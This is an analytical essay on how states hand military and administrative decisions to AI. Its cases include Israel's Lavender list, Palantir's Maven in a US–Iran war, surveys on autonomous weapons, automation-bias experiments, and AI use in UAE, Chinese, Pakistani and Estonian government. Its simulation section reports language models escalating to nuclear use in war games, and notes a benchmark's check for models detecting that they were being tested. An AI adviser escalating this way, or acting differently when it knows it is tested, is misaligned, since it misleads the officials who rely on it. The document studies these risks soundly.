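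About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% belonged to people with links to Hamas. The army then let officers accept the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour days, compared with more than 4,600 days at an hour per name.

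If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, but there are good reasons to doubt that it did. The officers said that they lowered the required score on days when they ran out of targets, which would normally add more doubtful names. Staff checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which could include policemen and civil defence workers who did no fighting. The error rate also depends on the staff's judgement, and no outsider has seen their results.

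+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compares a leaked count of dead militants with the total number of deaths. The resulting figure is sometimes cited in this debate, but it is not an error rate for AI, because many civilians died near a target or in attacks that had nothing to do with Lavender. Human policy also affected the number of civilian deaths. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies judging such harm by category rather than strike by strike.

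### What the Israeli military denies

In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) call it "completely false" that their software selects targets autonomously. They describe Lavender as a database that brings together existing intelligence on militants, and say that a name in it is not enough to make someone a target. They say an analyst must examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide whether to strike. In an earlier reply, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF say they use no AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

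The IDF's reply is hard to reconcile with a lecture that an Israeli intelligence colonel gave in 2023. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had used it in 2021. He also said that people make the final decisions. He may have meant a tool other than Lavender, or one the army no longer uses, but the IDF's reply mentions no such tool.

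The two accounts could both be true on the most important point, whether analysts examined each name. The IDF describe what their rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An analyst who glances at a name for 20 seconds has formally examined it, so the IDF can describe a decision-support system while the officers describe delegation. Computer records of how long analysts spent on each name could settle the question, but the IDF have not published any.

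Other reporting gives the officers limited support. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) relied on the same six people, whose accounts +972 had shared with the newspaper. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, draws on further interviews. The Jerusalem Post covered a report that senior Israeli officers disagreed about whether anyone checked the AI's recommendations carefully enough. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it did not give a rate of wrongful strikes.

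The officers say that after the attack of 7 October 2023 the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. Before that, officers investigated a few dozen senior commanders one by one, which they could not do for tens of thousands of people. Superiors also kept demanding more targets. The head of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had already complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The IDF give a different reason for their tools, saying that analysts have to search huge amounts of data because Hamas hides among civilians. The officers do not mention any fear that Hamas would get better AI, and the IDF's explanation does not present Hamas as a competitor in AI either.

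### How the United States chose targets in Iran

American planners in the 2026 war with Iran used Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. When a user selects one, Maven compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends some. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Before Maven, staff had to copy information between eight or nine systems.

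Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post story, Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* adds that the system recommended which weapon to use and that a person made the final decision.

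Officials have confirmed less than this. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said that his forces were using several AI tools to sift data and that people always made the final decision to strike. He did not name the tools (Sandboxx, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

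The pace of the strikes is better documented.

| Period | Targets struck | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | One every 86 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | One every three to five minutes |
| Up to 9 April | More than 13,000 | Roughly 300 a day |

Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports the total, which comes from the American military. CSIS says the first day's figure was ten times what was possible before Maven. But planners can prepare a war's first-day targets months in advance, so the later pace better shows how fast they worked during the fighting.

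The public does not know how carefully people reviewed each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American unit of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. At 400 targets a day, 20 people working eight hours each would have 24 minutes of one person's time per target, compared with 40 hours for 2,000 people. The number of people who worked on the Iranian targets is secret, so this calculation only illustrates how a smaller staff can reduce the time for review, even if a person approves every strike.

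### The strike on a girls' school

One American strike hit a girls' school in Iran by accident. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Defense One (2026) takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets officers move through the targeting process faster than they can check it.

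That is plausible, but the preliminary finding does not establish it. Old data can cause the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps and databases. To blame Maven, investigators would have to find that it proposed the school as a target, or that officers skipped a check because of the pace it made possible.

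Maven had contributed to at least one earlier civilian casualty. In February 2024 an American official said that its software had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, the first time the US military had publicly linked it to particular strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm.

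### Why the Pentagon built Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video and satellite imagery than its analysts could review. Jack Shanahan, the general who helped set up the project, called this "a problem we could not solve without AI", according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the New York Times report. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The project's first director said staff had spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

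Much of the unwatched video came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no comparable technology, so the backlog would have existed even without competition from China or Russia. Rivalry may better explain why the Pentagon later expanded Maven so quickly. Cooper also said that AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", but that speed would be useful against any enemy, including one without AI.

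The strongest outside attempt to limit delegation to AI came from Anthropic, a supplier whose terms restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the restriction. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide AI on classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal may mainly delay the Pentagon.

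### China's parade and America's drones

In September 2025 China displayed several drones designed to fly into battle beside crewed fighter jets. Frenkel and colleagues cite three American officials who said the Pentagon concluded that its own programme was behind. The Pentagon pressed companies to move faster. In March 2026 the American firm Anduril began building a similar drone, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months early. One defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

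The American programme began before the parade. The Air Force chose Anduril as one of two companies to develop such drones in April 2024, and Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. If the officials are right, the parade brought production forward by at most three months. Anduril may have been ahead of schedule for other reasons, and unnamed officials who want more money for drones have reason to stress the Chinese threat.

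The episode is decent evidence that one state reacts to another's weapons, but it is little evidence that states hand more decisions to AI in response. The Air Force can buy the Fury sooner without changing who approves its shots. American officials also could not tell from the parade how much the Chinese drones decide for themselves, because a parade shows aircraft and not their software. If they assume the Chinese drones decide a lot, they may give their own drones more freedom than China gives its own.

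### Enemy pressure, too few people and too much data

If Russia switched off its jammers, Ukraine would lose its main reason for on-board guidance, but it would still have another, its shortage of trained pilots. Self-guided drones help with that shortage because soldiers can learn to use them in between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS. The two causes overlap, since the shortage is partly the result of fighting an enemy with about three times as many people to draw on.

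Ukraine intercepts more Russian radio conversations than its staff can process, and this would still be true if Russia sent fewer soldiers but kept talking on the radio. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes and analyses the conversations, estimates that it saves 99% of the human work. The founder has a commercial interest in that figure, but the need for the software is easy to believe, and a police force with thousands of hours of recordings would have the same need.

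The three wars do not fit the prediction that armies delegate most when they face the strongest rivals. Ukraine is fighting for its survival against a larger army that also uses AI, yet its pilots still choose the targets. If the Israeli officers are telling the truth, Israel delegated more against Hamas, which had no comparable AI. Part of the reason may be who suffers from mistakes. A Ukrainian drone that picks the wrong person may kill a Ukrainian soldier, while the people Lavender wrongly listed were Palestinians.

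## Experiments on rivalry, delegation and escalation

Experimenters can separate rivalry from the other pressures that push armies towards AI in real wars. But most relevant experiments begin with AI already in a role and measure what follows. Only a few test whether facing a rival makes people want to give AI that role.

### Opinion when a rival builds autonomous weapons

In an early test, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz asked some Americans a plain question about autonomous weapons and gave others extra information first (*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, 2016). Respondents who read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. People also became more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops, which is a reason to use them even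 against an enemy without AI.

Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's study in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. She objected that he had given respondents only arguments in favour of the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he chose favourable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed, and he wanted to know how firm their opposition was. He also acknowledged that his convenience sample does not represent the whole population.

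Carpenter's objection is less of a problem for measuring the effect of rivalry than for answering her own question of what the public conscience demands. If similar groups differ only in whether they read about a foreign programme, the difference in their answers is the effect of reading about it. But in a real debate, people would also hear from opponents of the weapons, so the effect could be smaller.

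The more recent *AI on the Battlefield?* reports a similar experiment among 2,500 Americans. Respondents were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when told that rivals or allies were already developing them. The study concludes that security concerns can override opposition to weapons that many people consider taboo. The reaction to allies makes this less certain, because Americans have little to fear from an ally's weapons. Respondents who reacted to an ally's programme may have concluded that the weapons were normal, or that they worked. Isolating the effect of fearing a rival would require subtracting the effect of an ally's programme from that of a rival's.

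Competition from other countries did not change respondents' support for global limits on military AI. People can apparently want to match a rival's weapons and still favour a treaty. This fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking whether people would still want the weapons if the rival had verifiably given them up.

Gallup has published the clearest figures on the size of the shift, though they come from an ordinary poll.

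| Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of other countries' programmes | 39% | 48% |
| If other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 about developing AI weapons. When the question mentioned other nations developing them, opposition fell by 16 percentage points, or a third, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. The headline names China, but Gallup's published summary refers to "other nations". Gallup seems to have asked the same people both questions, so they could easily have guessed that the new information was supposed to matter. Its partner in the poll was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position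 in technological competition.

### Wanting a weapon and letting it decide

People may want their country to develop autonomous weapons but not use them. In a poll published by ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, only 21% of respondents wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted it to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even research. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. The question combined these two reasons, so it is unclear how many respondents agreed because they wanted to defend against enemies.

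On these figures, rivalry may lead many people to have the weapons ready but far fewer to use them. But that distinction could be hard to maintain, because an army can go from readiness to use by changing a setting.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured attitudes to delegation in more detail. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study in January 2026, in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated three lethal and three non-lethal military uses of AI. Each set included one use in which AI supported a human decision, one in which it acted with a human in the loop and one in which it acted autonomously. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country.

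People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of military AI, as were Europeans who distrusted Russia. But the best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may matter more than views on foreign policy.

They had also expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive, but found the opposite. They suggest that some respondents may see a dangerous technology as one their country can't do without. Another possibility is that people who think AI is powerful expect both more benefit and more harm from it. The survey did not vary what respondents knew about rivals' weapons, so it can't establish which explanation is right.

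Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If people were especially willing to use autonomous weapons against rival states, one would expect a difference. But the experiment did not test whether it matters if the enemy has autonomous weapons.

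The same experiment varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and people in the four countries reacted similarly to that information. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an American survey experiment, also finds that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend on whether people expect them to make more mistakes than weapons under human control. The public therefore seems to weigh the harm from accidents (c in the two-state example) as well as what a rival might gain.

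Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends partly on moral conviction. Someone who merely expects autonomous weapons to malfunction might accept them if falling behind China looked worse, but someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill would have no reason to change that view even if China built one.

### Automation bias: following the machine when it is wrong

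People can also delegate decisions unintentionally through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies, for example by accepting it against better evidence. In 2003, for example, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to a faulty identification by the system and an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings.

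Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by features such as the shape of the wings and tail.
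2. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.
3. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden.
4. In most rounds they received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

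Participants who knew a little about AI followed its advice more often than those who knew almost nothing or a lot. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their average.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
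| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Complete beginners distrust the machine, people with some background trust it too much, and experts know when to check it. If this is right, the most dangerous time for an army may be shortly after it introduces AI, when most of its staff have used the software but few understand it.

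However, the table counts every changed answer, including those where correct advice led someone to fix an error. Participants also did little better than chance, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from something described as well tested. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

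In the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with better-hidden features, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring the effect of a rival, because a fast enemy also leaves less time to think. But the increase may partly reflect the better-hidden features, and an enemy can hide its aircraft without using AI.

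### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compares them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly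 twice as often when the adviser, AI or human, was described as extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may have helped the cadets, but admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the beginning, answering 77% of practice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the public. They were at an American academy in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

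The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. There is reason to doubt this. The paper says it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to have included trials in which the two agreed. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four ninths of them, which makes about 1,560 trials before any filtering. The paper counts 1,592, which is too many if the trials with agreement were removed. If they were included, a participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as rejecting good advice.

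Soldiers sometimes reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew dismissed correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. More trust in the system could have prevented the shootdown.

The experiment could understate automation bias in real targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a targeting tool be right 200 times in a row has little reason to check its next recommendation carefully, while a participant who sees ten aircraft has no time to form a habit of trusting the aid without careful checks.

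In both aircraft experiments, every participant faced an adversary, and nothing in the task indicated whether that adversary used AI. The results therefore can't show whether a stronger rival makes people more willing to rely on a machine, though they help explain why human approval can become a formality.

### Language models in simulated crises

Some simulations go further by having language models act as governments and make all the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

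"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulated war games. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even without an initial conflict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history. It also lacked a human comparison, and people who play war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too.

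Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players the same year, in *Human vs. Machine*. They had teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked language models to simulate such teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. Some models were more aggressive than the experts. The results also depended on whether a model answered directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players, and in those discussions the simulated players agreed with each other far too easily.

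Lamparth and colleagues also told the models what kind of people were on the team. The choices did not differ significantly between a team of pacifists and a team of aggressive sociopaths. These models were therefore poor substitutes for human players, whose characters can affect their choices, and a government could not safely use them to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, could signal one intention and do something else, and chose a step on a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, but large strategic attacks were rare. The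 models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave in, and when threatened, they responded in kind more often than they complied.

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive in games with a known deadline. This suggests that testing an AI system in calm conditions may not predict how it behaves when time is running out, which is when a government might most want to use it.

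The 95% figure does not estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Payne designed the games as severe crises, and because they were simulations, using nuclear weapons killed nobody. The study covered only 21 games and three models, so a different crisis could easily have produced a different figure. It would help to compare the models with experienced officials playing the same games, as Lamparth did with experts.

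None of these simulations tests whether rivalry makes a government delegate decisions, because the researchers had already put the models in charge. If anything, the results give governments a reason to keep people involved, because they suggest greater expected harm from a system's own errors.

### The defence minister's dilemma

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios based on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The scenarios include choices about whether a country should hand more decisions to machines. In one, the defence minister of a medium-sized country has prototypes of drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister can commit to verifiable limits or speed up deployment, and the country's main rival is making the same choice at the same time.

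The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates alone gains a decisive advantage in the air, but if both accelerate, both face a constant risk of misfires. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit.

The same difference appears across many more scenarios, most of which do not involve weapons. The table gives the share of answers in which a model chose the action that was best for both sides together.

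| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Cobben and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it makes the two sides collectively worse off, and by that standard the models failed 39% of the time across all the games. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a purely self-interested player should accelerate. Grok may have interpreted the minister's position correctly and given no weight to the rival's interests, as many voters would expect of a real defence minister.

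The assurance games are more revealing, because restraint in them is in a player's own interest if the other side shows restraint too. Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with far more restraint in assurance games than in prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, and may have predicted that the other side would defect or not identified which game it was playing. A model that behaves this way can make a race worse even when both governments would prefer to avoid one.

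The scenarios have weaknesses. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote them and checked their quality. Two people who sorted a sample of 30 scenarios by type of game agreed on 26. The researchers found signs of test awareness in only 0.34% of the reasoning they examined, but a model could detect a test without writing that down. The payoffs are also much clearer in the scenarios than they would be in any intelligence report.

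The differences between models may be the most important result for a government that uses AI as an adviser. In the drone scenario, the rival and the payoffs were the same for every model, so the advice depended on which company had trained the adviser. Two rival governments that both consulted Grok would probably hear more arguments for acceleration than two that consulted Claude. The governments might not notice, because each would see only its own model's advice. Changing the rules of the games also improved results, by up to 31%, and mediation was the most effective change.

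### Why leaders may decide differently

Survey respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer. Most have also thought little about autonomous weapons, and Horowitz notes that they may have no settled opinion until someone frames the subject for them. Officials and politicians often do this framing. The surveys are therefore better evidence that the race argument persuades voters than that leaders delegate out of fear of a rival.

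Leaders also have information that respondents lack, such as test results and intelligence about the enemy. They consult officers who may have spent years working with a system, and they may lose office or start a war if it fails. This could make them more careful than the public, or more frightened. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public of the same age and education, so the public can be a misleading substitute. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys of American military personnel, who had some trust in AI in principle but held conservative views on how the military should use and supervise it.

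Researchers could test the claim about rivalry more directly by giving targeting officers the same set of AI recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and telling half the officers that the enemy had begun to approve its strikes automatically. If those officers spent less time on each recommendation and caught fewer errors than the rest, rivalry would have made them delegate more. An army could easily include this experiment in an ordinary exercise, though it might not want to publish how many errors its officers missed.

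## AI in civil administration, where no enemy forces the pace

Tax offices, courts and ministries can usually take another week over a decision without giving a foreign army an advantage. Yet some of these offices let software complete cases that no official looks at, while armies in recent wars still had a person approve each target, at least formally. This suggests that military rivalry is not the main reason states hand decisions to AI, because if it were, these offices should lag far behind the armed forces.

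### The United Arab Emirates: half the government in two years

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps by itself instead of only answering questions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him as wanting it for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, which gives them a reason to automate a service even if doing so doesn't improve it.

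The first federal agents have a more modest role, helping staff with tax audits, purchasing, customer enquiries and computer problems, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). Some of the seven emirates have gone further. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences without waiting for the holder to apply. In Ajman, an AI assistant can renew a shop's trade licence after arranging the renewal of its tenancy contract with the municipality. These are delegated decisions, though simple ones. WAM mentions human oversight "where required" but does not list the cases that require it.

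The published figures measure activity, not the quality of decisions. Dubai's electricity and water authority claims to have made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on the same system for matching payments to accounts, so much of the change may come from that one system. Abu Dhabi's service platform processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting requests to granting them.

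It is also unclear how much the federal government still intends to delegate. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a strategy under which agentic AI would "support" half of government operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). In WAM's translation, Sheikh Mohammed announces a strategy for "agentic AI", but The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) translates the same statement as "assistive AI". The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%, without giving a starting point. An office that is already right 95% of the time could make 90% fewer errors, but it could not become 90% more accurate.

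The UAE also wants AI to help write its laws. In April 2025 the cabinet created an office to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, so that an AI system can track the effects of laws and suggest changes. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the target is to speed up law-making by up to 70%. A later white paper describes a "digital twin" of the country's laws that proposes amendments and simulates their effects on the economy and society. Sharjah24's *UAE unveils first regulatory intelligence whitepaper in Davos* (2026) explains that people are to make the decisions at every critical stage, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the government puts coherent laws ahead of "faster law". However, if one system both drafts an amendment and predicts its effects, an official who relies on the prediction is not an independent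 check. The UAE also has no parliament that can block a bill, since its Federal National Council is mainly advisory.

Officials justify the programme by lower costs, faster services and the country's rank. Sheikh Mohammed wants the UAE's government to be the first in the world to use AI agents on this scale. The minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, speaks of building "the world's best government and the world's best country", according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* also lists better global standing as an official objective. None of these statements mentions an enemy. At the meeting where the November strategy was approved, ministers also reviewed foreign investment, which reached about 7.9% of GDP in 2025. A country that depends on foreign investors has good reason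 to issue licences quickly. This is competition between states, but a country that comes second loses only some investment and prestige.

### Chinese courts: less work for judges and more control over them

A district court in Shandong, China, introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice by the Blavatnik School of Government. The United States and China began to describe themselves as rivals in AI years later, so this rivalry cannot have started the practice. By 2023, 97% of Chinese courts had software that recommends similar cases and 91% had sentencing tools, according to an official report cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026). These figures don't measure how many judges follow the software's advice.

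China's Supreme People's Court forbids AI to decide cases in place of judges, however good the technology becomes, and lets judges refuse its help (*Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, said that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

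Judges in Shenzhen use a language model in three steps, according to Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes the reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text. This keeps the decision with the judge better than a ruling drafted by the model would. But judges often discover that a decision was wrong by writing out the reasons, and a model told to justify a decision will usually produce an argument for it. Liu and Li suspect that the procedure strengthens judges' first opinions, though their experiment gave mixed results. The model's reasoning may also be weak. On LawBench, a Chinese test for legal AI, models predicted criminal sentences well but did much worse when they had to cite or apply particular articles of law. Sprick found no results for the Supreme People's Court's own model.

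The Shenzhen court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). For a judge who works 2,000 hours a year, the time per case would have fallen from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the number of lawsuits, the mix of cases or the number of judges may also have changed. The court also built its AI system in 2024, so judges may already have used it that year.

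Court leaders give workload as one reason for using AI, and the Supreme People's Court's rules also cite fighting corruption and supervising judges. In the province of Jiangsu, software predicts the sentence, compares it with the judge's and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a set limit. If it predicts two years in prison and the judge imposes three, the judge may have to explain why. A judge can avoid trouble by staying close to the prediction, so the software can influence sentences without deciding them. It is unclear whether the right to refuse AI covers software that checks the judge.

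The police use AI for control more openly. In Xinjiang, a surveillance platform aimed at Chinese citizens rather than a foreign rival flags people as suspicious for things like using a virtual private network or having too many children. The Blavatnik School reports that police have used these alerts as grounds for detention.

### A better test in Pakistan

An experiment in Pakistan provides much stronger evidence about what AI does for courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second.

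The researchers then compared districts with different shares of trained users. In the median district, the tool and training led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests the judges did not become careless, although that figure leaves out people who cannot afford to appeal. Mehmood and colleagues helped to build JudgeGPT, but they registered their analysis in advance.

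The gain in Pakistan is far smaller than Shenzhen's 50%. The two figures are not fully comparable, since only some judges in each Pakistani district had the tool and Shenzhen's system covers 85 procedures. Still, the difference is a reason to be sceptical of before-and-after figures from a court promoting its own software.

Although India is a powerful military rival, Pakistan's courts adopted AI because of their backlog. The country had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50, mainly because fewer additional judges are needed.

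### Estonia automates simple cases

Estonia has about 1.3 million people and cannot staff large offices, so it automated many services long before language models existed. When parents register a birth, the social insurance board's system works out which family benefits they can receive and sends them an offer to confirm online. The tax authority pre-fills income tax returns with data from employers and banks, and Estonian law lets the authority issue some decisions without an official taking part.

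Most of these services need no AI because they apply fixed rules to reliable records. A child's age and the amount of a benefit leave little to interpret. When a case requires a prediction, Estonia keeps an official in charge. Since 2020 its unemployment fund has used a machine learning model to estimate how likely a person is to find work, and a counsellor uses the estimate to decide how much help to offer. The often repeated story that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims was false, and its justice ministry denied it in 2022.

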